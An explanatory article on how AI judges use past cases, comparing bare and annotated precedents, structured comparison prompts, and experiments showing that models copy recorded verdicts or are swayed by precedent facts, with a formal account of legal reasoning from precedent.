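# Annotated precedents and structured comparison prompts for AI judges

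## How AI judges use past cases

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict on a case or on another model's response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists three common formats: the judge scores one response on a scale, picks the better of two, or grades a response against a reference answer. AI judges can evaluate large sets of responses without human annotators, and developers use their verdicts to test and train models.

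In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to write answers that score higher. A program can check arithmetic or code and compute the reward, but it can't check whether a doctor may keep a diagnosis from a patient. People disagree about such questions and there is no answer key, so developers use a judge's verdict instead. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced AI feedback guided by written principles. A model chose which of two responses better fitted a principle, and a second model, trained on those choices, supplied the reward. The researchers did this work at Anthropic, which published a new set of principles for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude uses that document to rank possible responses, and the rankings can be used to train later versions.

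A model trained this way can learn whatever its judge favours. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Google model argue moral dilemmas from classic novels, then used its preferences between pairs of its own arguments as the reward. On a separate set of arguments, the untrained judge agreed with human raters in 78.5% of the pairs where it gave a stable answer. Of the style features they measured, the reward most favoured words like "must" and "should". After training, the model reversed its verdict less often when the order of the options changed (6.6% of ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%), but its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes a reward in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores moral reasoning from 0 to 4, with no validation of those scores against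 human moral judgments.

### Why principles alone leave verdicts open

Written principles are short and easy to debate in public, but judges disagree about how to apply them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from Claude's earlier constitution and asked five judge models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85%. A single dissenter counted as disagreement. The judges were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and a current panel might well do better, but it would still have to decide what "humanity's benefit" covers.

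Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, attributes the problem to general language. A model told to be just and fair interprets those words according to its training data, in ways the developer cannot easily foresee. Decided cases show what the words have meant in practice. Caputo concedes that a model also brings its own prior sense of justice to the cases, but the developer has chosen them and knows what they contain. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) similarly criticizes the guidelines of online communities, which moderators interpret differently in edge cases, and bases decisions on past ones instead. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose collections of judged cases to complement written principles.

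Precedents are one of several ways to reduce disagreement among AI judges. He et al. tried two others, rewriting ambiguous rules and telling every judge to follow the same interpretive strategy, and both worked.

An AI judge's precedents are past cases in its prompt, each consisting of the facts and the recorded verdict. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with a fact sheet followed by a line giving the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a typical common-law judgment contains the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling on that issue, and the result. A fact sheet with a verdict includes only the facts and the result, so the AI judge has to infer why the case was decided that way.

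### Four cases of concealment

The guess matters because no two cases are identical. Lawyers ask whether an earlier case is the same as the new one in all *relevant* respects, and a bare precedent does not identify those respects. Suppose an AI judge sees four precedents about hiding something from another person. A nurse hides a medication error from the patient, and a doctor withholds a diagnosis from a patient who asked for it, to spare them distress. The recorded verdict in both is "wrong". In an office, colleagues hide their plans for a surprise party, and someone keeps a gift secret from its recipient. The recorded verdict in both is "acceptable".

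The medical verdicts are consistent with the American Medical Association's (AMA) code of ethics. The AMA considers it unacceptable to withhold information from patients without their knowledge or consent, except in emergencies, and it tells physicians to disclose medical errors.

A feature is a property of a case that may count for or against a verdict. Two features separate the first pair of precedents from the second. The wrongful concealments took place in a hospital, and in both of them the hidden fact bears on a decision the person is entitled to make. A patient who knows of the error or the diagnosis can choose a treatment, refuse one, or find another doctor, whereas nobody needs to know about a party to make that kind of decision. The second feature is the deciding feature, meaning the reason the precedents came out as they did. "Hospital" is a surface feature, which coincides with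 the verdicts but is not a reason for them. A judge that looks only at the four verdicts cannot tell which feature decided them, because each fits all four. Human judges face the same problem, and Caputo asks what a court should do when precedent supports several possible rules equally well.

The doctor's good intentions, at least, drop out. The doctor means to be kind and so do the party planners, and the verdicts differ.

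Two new cases distinguish the candidates. In one, hospital staff hide a farewell party from a patient who is about to go home. In the other, a manager hides an upcoming job cut from an employee who is about to sign a mortgage.

| Case | Hospital? | Bears on a decision the person is entitled to make? | Recorded verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse hides a medication error | yes | yes | wrong |
| Doctor withholds a requested diagnosis | yes | yes | wrong |
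| Colleagues hide a surprise party | no | no | acceptable |
| Colleague keeps a gift secret | no | no | acceptable |
| New: staff hide a patient's farewell party | yes | no | none yet |
| New: manager hides a coming job cut | no | yes | none yet |

A judge that has learned to rely on "hospital" will condemn the farewell party and excuse the manager, while one that has learned to rely on the deciding feature will give the opposite verdict in each case. The first judge makes a spurious analogy, which means it applies a precedent's verdict to a new case because the two share a surface feature. Test cases like these, in which the surface feature and the deciding feature point to opposite verdicts, are called disambiguating cases.

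Both are needed. A third reading also fits the four precedents: concealment is acceptable when the person will find out soon anyway. This reading excuses the party, the gift and the farewell party, but a judge that follows it will also wrongly excuse concealing the job cut, because the employee will find out about that soon too. A capable model may get both new cases right without the precedents, since it has already learned a good deal about mortgages and parties. The danger of following the wrong reading is greater when the model's own knowledge doesn't settle the question and it has to rely on the precedents.

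Surface features are easy to rely on because they are often good evidence. Facts that hospital staff hide from patients usually matter to the patients' decisions, so "hospital" will predict the right verdict most of the time. A test set of ordinary cases therefore won't show that a judge is relying on it.

### Two ways to prevent the wrong analogy

One method changes the precedent. An annotated precedent states the deciding features along with the facts and the verdict, and in fuller versions it also lists the features that were outweighed. Here is the doctor's case bare:

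> Facts: A patient asks for a diagnosis. The doctor withholds it to spare the patient distress.
> Recorded verdict: wrong.

And annotated:

> Facts: A patient asks for a diagnosis. The doctor withholds it to spare the patient distress.
> Recorded verdict: Wrong.
> Deciding feature: The hidden fact bears on a decision the patient is entitled to make.
> Outweighed feature: The doctor wanted to prevent distress.

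The annotation leaves out the hospital, and the job cut now resembles the doctor's case more than it resembles the surprise party. How far a precedent reaches depends on how broadly the annotator words the deciding feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which a manufacturer was liable after a woman fell ill from drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ruling could cover beverages, things people consume, or any article that can injure if its maker is careless, and readers usually have to work out which from the court's reasoning. If the annotator of the doctor's case had written "the diagnosis bears on the choice of treatment", the precedent would not apply to the mortgage. The wording can also be too broad. The AMA's code tells physicians to honour a patient's genuine request not to receive certain information, even though that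 information may bear just as much on the patient's decisions. A court would distinguish that case by pointing to a further fact, here the patient's own request, that takes it out of the earlier ruling while leaving the earlier result intact.

The other method changes the judge's instructions and leaves the precedents as they are. A structured comparison prompt makes the judge list the features of the new case and of each precedent, compare the cases on those features, and only then give a verdict. For the job cut, the judge would have to write down that the employee is about to take on a large debt without knowing a fact that matters to that decision, and then look for precedents that share this feature, before it could liken the case to the surprise party because both happen in an office. The prompt adds no information about why the precedents were decided as they were. Without annotations,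 even a judge that fills in its list conscientiously can put "takes place at work" at the top and draw the same spurious analogy. Annotations do add this information, but they are only as good as the person or model that wrote them. Developers can combine the two methods by asking the judge to check each annotated feature against the new case.

### Better verdicts and faithful reasons

Both methods leave a written record of features, but showing that this record describes how the judge decided requires separate evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which the reasons a judge states are the ones that produced its verdict. Testing whether a method improves verdicts means comparing them with the right answers, above all on disambiguating cases.

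Yao and colleagues report a refund request in which a model's stated reason differed from what changed its verdict, though the question is one of policy, not morals. A guest complains that the hot water in a rented flat runs out after about ten minutes. The model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, saw three near-copies of the request whose facts called for denial. When the recorded verdicts on them were denials, it approved the request in none of six attempts. When the experimenters relabelled the same three cases as approvals, it approved the request in all six. In one of those approvals, it cited the relevant policy clause and said the hot water counted as an advertised amenity that did not function. The clause was in the prompt under both conditions, so it cannot explain the change.

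A method can therefore produce the right verdict without a faithful reason, or the reverse. For example, a judge given annotated precedents might correctly condemn the manager because the word "mortgage" signals high stakes, then copy the deciding feature from the annotation as its reason, even though that feature played no part in the verdict. Another judge might wrongly condemn the farewell party because of the hospital setting and cite that setting as its reason. Because this reason is faithful, a reader of the output can see what to fix.

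*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), building on work by Haas and colleagues, makes a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. It warns that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Common tests are poorly suited to detecting this. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that most of them identify the morally relevant features in advance and assess only the verdict. The model therefore doesn't have to pick out those features itself, which is the step where a spurious analogy arises.

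Correct verdicts with unfaithful reasons are good enough for a developer who uses the verdicts as reward, as long as the feature that drives the judge's verdict occurs together with the one it cites. To find out which feature matters, the developer can change one and leave everything else the same, for instance by moving the farewell party from the hospital to the patient's home. If the verdict changes, the setting affected it, whatever reason the judge gave.

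## What a past case does to a verdict when its reasons are left out

A precedent given without its reasons could move an AI judge's decision on a new case through either its facts or its recorded verdict. Annotation has to improve on the effect these two parts have without the reasons. Yao and colleagues, who reported the hot-water request, designed their audit to measure the two effects separately. Their cases are requests for refunds, repairs and waived penalties, so the results bear only indirectly on moral questions.

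### Varying the verdicts and the facts separately

The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's penalty relief, as five or six numbered criteria each. They wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant and gave each one to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four times without precedents. They kept the 65 that the model approved at least once and denied at least once.

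Judges are easier to sway on close calls like these. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave twelve models a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers before a new item. The run shifted the next verdict by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was roughly twice as strong on items where the model's answers already varied without it. The audit's numbers would probably be smaller for requests with an obvious answer.

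For every request, Yao and colleagues wrote six near-copies, changing between one and five details in each. Under the policy, three should be approved and three denied. In the near-copies of the hot-water request that should be approved, the host cancels the day before check-in, the flat has no hot water at all during a winter stay, or it has no running water. In those that should be denied, the shower head sprays slightly to one side, the guests have emptied the tank by leaving the tap on for an hour, or they complain three weeks after checkout without evidence. Three annotators who had not helped write the cases judged 70 of the near-copies from the policy alone, and their consensus matched the intended verdict every time.

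The judge read the policy, the request, and three precedents, which were near-copies of the request and all of the same kind. The researchers marked all three precedents "approve", marked all three "deny", or left the verdicts out, so some of the recorded verdicts were deliberately wrong. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate for the request, with 390 decisions in each cell. Without precedents, the rate was 51.5%.

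| Facts of the three precedents | Recorded as "deny" | No verdict shown | Recorded as "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| qualify for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| rule approval out | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

The label effect, L, is the rise in the approval rate when the recorded verdicts change from "deny" to "approve" and the facts stay the same, averaged over the two rows:

> L = ½ × [(40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)] = ½ × (33.6 + 44.6) = 39.1 percentage points

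The facts contrast, F, is the change when approvable precedents replace deniable ones and neither kind has a verdict:

> F = 34.6 − 58.5 = −23.9 percentage points

The published figure is −23.8, presumably calculated from unrounded rates. The minus sign means DeepSeek approved fewer requests when given past cases that deserved approval.

In two of the cells, the precedents have the correct verdicts. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests when shown approvable cases recorded as approvals and 32.1% when shown deniable cases recorded as denials, both below the 51.5% it approved with no precedents. Three correctly decided approvals therefore made the model less likely to approve a similar request, because the facts of those cases lowered approval by more than the verdicts raised it.

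### Copying the recorded verdict

DeepSeek's L was positive under all nine policies. In a separate test with six invented policies, L fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points, still a large effect, when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

Yao and colleagues then gave the same requests to the small, middle and large models of both the Claude and GPT families. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, called same-rule, which changes only the details that bear on the criterion that makes the request a close call. They added this set because many of the original approvable near-copies qualify under a different criterion. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval includes zero.

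| Model | L, original | L, same-rule | F, original | F, same-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
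| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the recorded verdicts. The researchers detected no positive L in the other three, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Sol moved slightly away from the verdicts with the same-rule cases. An average near zero can hide shifts in opposite directions. With the same-rule cases, for example, "approve" verdicts raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20. The researchers chose the requests because DeepSeek wavered on them, so some may have been easy for the other models.

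Yao and colleagues tested two instructions on DeepSeek, and both reduced the effect without removing it. Warning the model that past decisions may have been recorded wrongly, and that the written criteria decide, reduced L from that run's baseline of 39.0 points to 21.8. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions at all reduced L to 29.1. The warning appears to have worked better than the ban, although the intervals overlap.

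When the researchers showed DeepSeek precedents from another request under the same policy, L was 6.3 points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 39.6 for near-copies of the request itself. DeepSeek mostly copied verdicts from cases almost identical to the new one. A spurious analogy is hardest to notice in such cases, because a near-copy shares most of the request's details but may differ in the one that decides the verdict.

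#### Wrong verdicts in a store of cases

A system such as Case Law Grounding retrieves precedents from a store of past decisions. To imitate this, Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a store with their correct verdicts and used a keyword search to pick three for each request. For 61 of the 65 requests, the search returned only the request's own near-copies. When the researchers flipped every verdict in the store, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the flipped verdicts. It still moved 15.6 points after they removed each request's own near-copies from the search. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

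Moving towards a wrong precedent doesn't always produce a wrong answer, so the researchers also compared the verdicts with the annotators' consensus on 39 requests. Flipping the store reduced DeepSeek's agreement with the annotators by 23.9 points. Surprisingly, retrieving correctly decided cases also lowered agreement for Opus and Sol, by 19.7 and 15.4 points compared with seeing no precedents. The annotators' answers are an imperfect standard, because the policy doesn't directly settle most of these requests. But the loss is large, and L cannot explain it in models that do not follow recorded verdicts.

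### Comparing the new case with the facts

A possible explanation is the facts contrast, F, which was negative in all six Claude and GPT models with both sets of near-copies, ranging from −12.8 to −41.0 points. On the same-rule cases, the two largest models had the strongest contrasts. Removing the recorded verdicts from a store would therefore not make its cases neutral.

In the hot-water example, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six attempts without precedents. It approved all six times when shown deniable near-copies without their verdicts, and never when shown approvable ones. After reading an approvable case about a flat with no running water, it called ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience, which the policy excludes. After reading a deniable case about a crooked shower head, it called the same ten minutes a significant problem with a listed amenity.

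Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. In *discriminative inference*, the judge notices what the approvable precedents have and the request lacks, and treats the difference as a reason to deny, whether or not the policy makes it decisive. For instance, the guest had some hot water and stayed in the flat, while the guests in the precedents had none or left. In *contrast bias*, serious cases raise the judge's standard, so a moderate complaint looks weaker than it would on its own. Similarly, researchers have found that language models rating search results give lower scores to documents judged after highly relevant ones.

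The researchers split the requests by the annotators' answer to look for evidence of either a general rise in the judge's standard or discriminative inference. If the judge used the precedents to find differences that matter under the policy, one might expect F to be concentrated among requests that deserve denial. DeepSeek's F was −25.0 points for those requests and −24.6 for the ones that deserve approval. A general rise in the standard would produce this pattern, but so would discriminative inference if the judge picked up differences that the policy treats as irrelevant. Near-copies are poorly suited to separating the two explanations, since any case serious enough to raise the standard also has something that the request lacks.

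The comparison lowered the best judge's agreement with the annotators. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with them in 94.9% of its decisions when it saw no precedents, and less often in every condition where it saw precedents without verdicts.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, found both effects in a setting without precedents. They asked small open-weight models to judge 25 unrelated items, such as possibly harmful comments, in one prompt, and then edited the output just before a chosen item. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions. Keeping the verdicts but replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%.

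### Choosing precedents by similarity

DeepSeek copied verdicts mostly from near-copies, and retrieval systems are built to find near-copies. Finding them is useful when the verdict on the closest case is also right for the new one. *DA-RAC* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from retrieving close cases for a judge that picks the better of two responses to a question. For each new question, the method uses a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to find the five closest examples in a pool of judged ones, and puts them in the prompt. The researchers compared this with sets of examples that stayed the same for every question. The table gives accuracy on 50 test items, averaged over three runs.

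| Precedents shown | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| fixed, chosen at random | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| fixed, chosen for diversity | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| fixed, closest to the pool's average | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| selected for each question | 91.3% | 84.7% |

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did worse with the random precedents than with none, and much better with the selected ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant precedents mislead a judge, but the evidence is thin. A gap of 18 points amounts to nine test items, the random precedents were drawn only once, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher with them than with no precedents.

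The gain from selection may also come from copying. In this benchmark the correct answer is always option 0, so a judge that always answers 0 scores 100%, as Wu and colleagues note. The precedents come from the same benchmark, so their recorded verdicts should all be 0 too. A judge could then improve its score by copying the verdict of the nearest case, without learning anything about what makes a response better. In the audit, DeepSeek copied far more from near-copies than from other requests, and the same tendency here would raise scores more with selected precedents than with random ones. A test set in which similar questions have opposite answers would show whether the judge had learned more than to copy.

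### Correct examples that lower accuracy

A developer can check every recorded verdict and still choose precedents that do harm. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested this on simpler tasks than moral judgment, starting with classifying sentences as positive or negative. They put 32 correctly labelled examples in the prompt and rewrote some of them, keeping every label correct. For instance, a sentence saying that the writer *can* call a film wonderful became one saying that the writer *can't*, and its label changed from positive to negative.

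When the researchers rewrote all 32 examples, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%. Accuracy fell much less when they replaced example sentences with neutral facts, such as one about the sun rising in the east, so distraction alone does not explain the drop. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of negations leads a model to treat reversing a sentence's apparent meaning as part of the rule, and so to reverse sentences that contain no negation.

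The two Llama models are small and old. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected in the same test. On a set of hard logic problems, where the researchers added irrelevant facts to eight worked examples and shuffled the premises, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below the 53.0% it scored without examples. Qwen3.5-27B went from 87.1% to 86.6%. Stronger models seem less affected by such misleading but correct examples. In the audit, however, larger models were not generally less influenced by the facts of other cases. The difference between the tasks may matter, since a sentence's sentiment is usually clear, while a close call leaves room for comparison.

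### Examples that fit more than one rule

The four concealment precedents have a different defect. Their verdicts and facts may all be correct, yet they fit both a rule based on "hospital" and one based on the deciding feature. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the problem with countries and cities. The examples "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris" fit both the capital and the largest city, but the next item, the United States, has a different answer under each rule. Adding "Australia: Sydney" and "Turkey: Istanbul" rules out the capital.

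In a follow-up, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat this as a problem of evidence. Suppose that a model starts with some odds between rule A and rule B. Under Bayes' rule, each example multiplies those odds by

> P(recorded answer | facts, rule A) ÷ P(recorded answer | facts, rule B)

If both rules predict the recorded answer equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. So a hundred more hidden diagnoses and surprise parties would leave a judge as undecided between "hospital" and the deciding feature as the first four did. But a single precedent in which hospital staff hide a farewell party and the verdict is "acceptable" would favour the deciding feature.

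The same researchers tested the idea with arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 17, as hours do at 12 on a clock. The hidden rule was addition, and the alternatives were subtraction and multiplication. The inputs 0 and 0 give 0 under all three rules. Some other inputs give a different answer under each rule, so an example that uses them identifies the rule. The researchers varied the share of identifying examples and trained small neural networks to infer the rule. After 16 examples, the average error was 0.287 when a quarter of the examples identified the rule, and 0.014 when all of them did.

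Large language models showed a similar difference on a less controlled task, naming the sport that the researchers had assigned to a country. The identifying examples used distinctive national sports, and the ambiguous ones used sports linked to the country in ways that several rules could explain. With eight identifying examples, Qwen3-235B answered 60.2% of the questions correctly. With ambiguous examples, it answered 26.5% correctly after two and 20.2% after eight, so adding more didn't help. Each pool had only ten examples, and the two pools may have differed in more than ambiguity, so the arithmetic test is better evidence for the mechanism.

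### What an annotation has to correct

A precedent recorded without reasons can mislead a judge through its verdict or its facts, and the two errors call for different notes. If someone has wrongly recorded a denial for the flat with no running water, a stated reason gives the judge something to check. "Denied because the guest caused the problem" conflicts with facts in which the guest did nothing, but "deny" alone doesn't show how the mistake arose. This check fails if the annotator has invented a plausible reason for the wrong verdict.

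When a precedent's verdict is right but its facts could mislead a judge, the annotation has to specify how far the precedent applies. For the same flat, it could state that an advertised amenity did not work and that a refund does not require a total loss of water. This would help a judge that mistakes the precedent's severity for a requirement for approval, as in discriminative inference. It might do little against contrast bias, because a judge could accept the note and still consider having only ten minutes of hot water a trivial problem after reading about a flat with none.

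## Recording the deciding features in each past case

The notes suggested for the flat with no running water gave the reason for a verdict or limited how far it reaches. A full annotation does both by sorting the features of the case. To the deciding and outweighed features, it adds those that supported the verdict without deciding it, and it records which verdict each feature favours. It can also name properties that the annotator considered and judged irrelevant. For the withheld diagnosis, it might look like this:

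> Facts: A patient asks for a diagnosis. The doctor withholds it to spare the patient distress.
> Recorded verdict: wrong.
> For "wrong", deciding: The hidden fact bears on a decision the patient is entitled to make.
> For "wrong", supporting: The patient asked for the information.
> For "acceptable", outweighed: The doctor wanted to prevent distress.
> Irrelevant: The events took place in a hospital.

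The annotator marks the patient's request as a supporting feature because they believe the verdict would have been the same without it. Marking it as a deciding feature would change which new cases the precedent covers.

A bare list of dimensions contains much less. In the case repositories project, Feng and colleagues asked legal experts what matters when an AI system answers requests for legal advice. One request came from the owner of an online game company that sells its users' data. The experts' dimensions included where the game operates, what kind of data the company collects, and, in one expert's words, "Do the users include minors?" A dimension like this is a question to ask about a case, and it doesn't record the answer or which response the answer favours. For the four concealment precedents, a judge could learn what to look at from a list such as "setting, importance of the hidden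 fact, motive", but the list wouldn't distinguish the hospital setting from the deciding feature.

A free-text rationale has the opposite problem. Suppose the annotator writes, "The patient had asked and needed the diagnosis to choose a treatment, so the doctor should have disclosed it, however kind the motive." A reader can see which way each feature counts and that the kind motive was outweighed, but can't tell whether the request was necessary for the verdict. It's therefore unclear whether the precedent covers someone who never asked. Free text does keep details that a list of features omits, such as degree. The feature "The hot water did not work properly" is true both of a flat with ten minutes of hot water and of one with none, and the models in the refund audit reacted to that difference. A sentence of explanation is therefore worth keeping next to the sorted features.

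### What a stated reason adds

The philosopher John Horty's account of legal precedent, set out most recently in a book (Horty 2025), can make the value of separating deciding from supporting features exact. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins 2026) restates the account's two main versions. In both, a precedent has a set of features F, a winning side s, and a reason R, the set of features the court relied on. F<sub>s</sub> is the set of features in F that favour s, and F<sub>o</sub> is the set that favour the other side. R is always part of F<sub>s</sub>.

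The decision shows that R outweighs any combination of the opposing features in that case, and later courts must not contradict this ranking. For a new case with features N, of which N<sub>o</sub> favour the other side, the precedent forces a decision for s if

> R ⊆ N and N<sub>o</sub> ⊆ F<sub>o</sub>

This means the new case contains the whole reason R and no opposing features beyond those R has already outweighed. A court that decided the other way would have to rely on some of those outweighed features, ranking them above R when the earlier court ranked them below it. Horty calls this the reason model.

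His result model ignores R. It is the verdict-only rule, under which the precedent forces s if

> F<sub>s</sub> ⊆ N and N<sub>o</sub> ⊆ F<sub>o</sub>

The new case must now contain every feature that favoured s. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) calls this *a fortiori* reasoning, meaning that all the differences between the two cases leave the new one at least as strong for the same outcome. A court that doesn't know which features were enough can be sure of the result only when every favouring feature is present again. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the verdict-only rule as a special case of the reason-based one, in which the reason contains every favouring feature. So stating a reason never reduces the number of new cases a precedent settles, and usually increases it.

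To apply both rules to the job cut, suppose that the manager keeps quiet to spare the employee worry, and that the employee hasn't asked whether the job is safe.

| Feature | Favours | Withheld diagnosis | Hidden job cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden fact bears on a decision the person is entitled to make | wrong | yes, deciding | yes |
| The person asked for the information | wrong | yes, supporting | no |
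| The person hiding it wanted to prevent distress | acceptable | yes, outweighed | yes |

Under the reason-based rule, the diagnosis precedent requires the verdict "wrong" because the deciding feature is present and the only opposing feature is a kind motive, which was outweighed in the precedent. Under the verdict-only rule, the precedent doesn't decide this case because the request is missing, so a judge could excuse the manager without contradicting it.

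Suppose the manager has also signed a confidentiality agreement, which favours "acceptable". Neither rule forces a verdict any more, because confidentiality wasn't a factor in the diagnosis precedent. The judge may distinguish the precedent, but under the reason-based rule it must rely on the agreement to do so, because the kind motive alone can't excuse the manager. If the judge excuses the manager because of the agreement, that decision ranks confidentiality above the employee's need to know, and later judges have to respect both this ranking and the one from the diagnosis precedent.

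The verdict-only rule still works only if someone has listed the features of each case and marked which side each feature favors. A bare precedent in an AI judge's prompt doesn't include these annotations. The rules also describe what a consistent judge would have to do, and only testing can show whether a language model given the same annotations does it.

#### Irrelevant and absent features

Horty's account has no category for irrelevant properties, which are simply left out of F. But an AI judge usually reads the facts as well as the annotation, and may count the hospital as a feature favouring "wrong" even if no annotator did. Suppose the surprise-party precedent was decided because the person would be glad of the surprise. The patient in the farewell party case would be glad too, but a judge that counts the hospital against the staff sees an opposing feature that was absent from the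 office case, and so was never outweighed there. The precedent then no longer forces "acceptable". The line "Irrelevant: The events took place in a hospital" in the diagnosis precedent is meant to prevent this mistake. The surprise-party annotation could hardly include such a line, since nobody writing about an office would think to mention hospitals.

Absent features need similar care. The employee in the job-cut case did not ask. If an annotator enters "the person did not ask" as a feature favouring "acceptable", the diagnosis precedent no longer forces a verdict. The patient in that precedent did ask, so it doesn't show that the features behind its verdict outweigh the absence of a request. Prakken's *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint* (2021) examines this difference between a missing feature and a negated one. In Mullins's example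 from trade secret disputes, bribing a company's employee counts against the defendant, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in the defendant's favour. If a fact sheet doesn't mention a request, the person may not have asked, or the writer may have left it out. An annotation should therefore have a separate entry for "unknown", and the annotator has to decide for each feature whether its absence favours either verdict.

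Sorting features by the side they favor also lets a program check the recorded verdicts for consistency. *A Modal Logic* gives an example of two precedents in which the plaintiff lost the case with more features for the plaintiff and fewer for the defendant, but won the weaker one. Either at least one verdict is wrong or the list of features is incomplete. A program could not make this comparison if the cases were stored without their sorted features.

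#### Enlarging the recorded reason

A recorded reason constrains later judges only if they don't change it. Mullins describes a dispute over an assistance dog that an airline refused to carry. The dog was on a leash and posed a safety or hygiene risk, and the court found for the passenger because the dog was an assistance animal. In the next case, the assistance dog is not on a leash. Under the reason-based rule, the passenger wins again. A court that dislikes this outcome can reinterpret the first decision as requiring that the dog be both an assistance animal and on a leash, so the precedent no longer applies.

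Mullins proves that if courts may reread a precedent's reasons without limit, they can enlarge each reason until it contains every feature that favoured the winner. The two rules would then force the same decisions, and the stated reasons would have no formal effect. Horty regards such rereadings as overruling the precedent. Mullins largely agrees, but calls this a constrained form of overruling because the court must still respect the precedent's facts and outcome.

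An AI judge could make the same move by accepting the diagnosis precedent but arguing that it depended on the patient's request. If the annotation marks the request as only a supporting feature, a reader can see that this argument contradicts the record. The same argument would look like an ordinary reading of a free-text rationale that mentioned the request and the treatment in one sentence.

### Who writes the annotations

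All of this assumes that the features, sides and reasons are already known. In practice, experts, students or language models have to supply them, and the available evidence on how well they do this comes from law.

Feng and colleagues held six online workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers, in groups of three or four. The experts discussed cases drawn from an initial set of 33, many from a legal-advice forum, and considered which of five kinds of AI response would be appropriate, from refusing to answer to giving specific advice. The workshops produced 28 dimensions. Because the experts presented their dimensions to one another and commented on them, the list doesn't show what each would have written alone.

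In the project's next steps, a language model varies each case along a dimension, for example by changing whether the advertisers also collect data, and members of the public then rate the possible responses. The people who supply the verdicts are therefore not the ones who named the dimensions, and the involvement of minors may have mattered greatly to a lawyer but not at all to the raters. To find out which dimensions decided the verdicts, someone would have to ask the raters why they chose their ratings.

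*AnnoCaseLaw* (Franzone, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recording reasons. It contains 471 US court opinions on negligence, in which three final-year law students, supervised by a legal scholar, highlighted 12,538 passages. One category covers the court's application of the law to the facts. The students were to mark only the minimum needed to reach the decision, which is close to Horty's R. But the highlights don't divide the reasoning into features or show which features were outweighed.

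One student annotated each opinion, and the researchers did not measure how often two students would have chosen the same passages. This matters for interpreting their September and October 2026 test of language models. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of the students' sentences that a model found with the share of the model's selections that the students had also marked. The best models scored about 80% on facts and outcomes. On reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 55.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 54.3%. Both found about three-quarters of the students' sentences, but more than half of their selections were sentences the students had not marked. Gemma 4, a much smaller open model, was more selective and found only 54% of the students' sentences.

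Some of that gap may be due to the students, since no model could score close to 100% if two students would often have disagreed about which sentences were necessary. Even so, the results suggest that the reasons a model extracts should be checked. Marking too much enlarges R, which makes the precedent apply to fewer new cases, and missing a necessary sentence makes it apply to too many.

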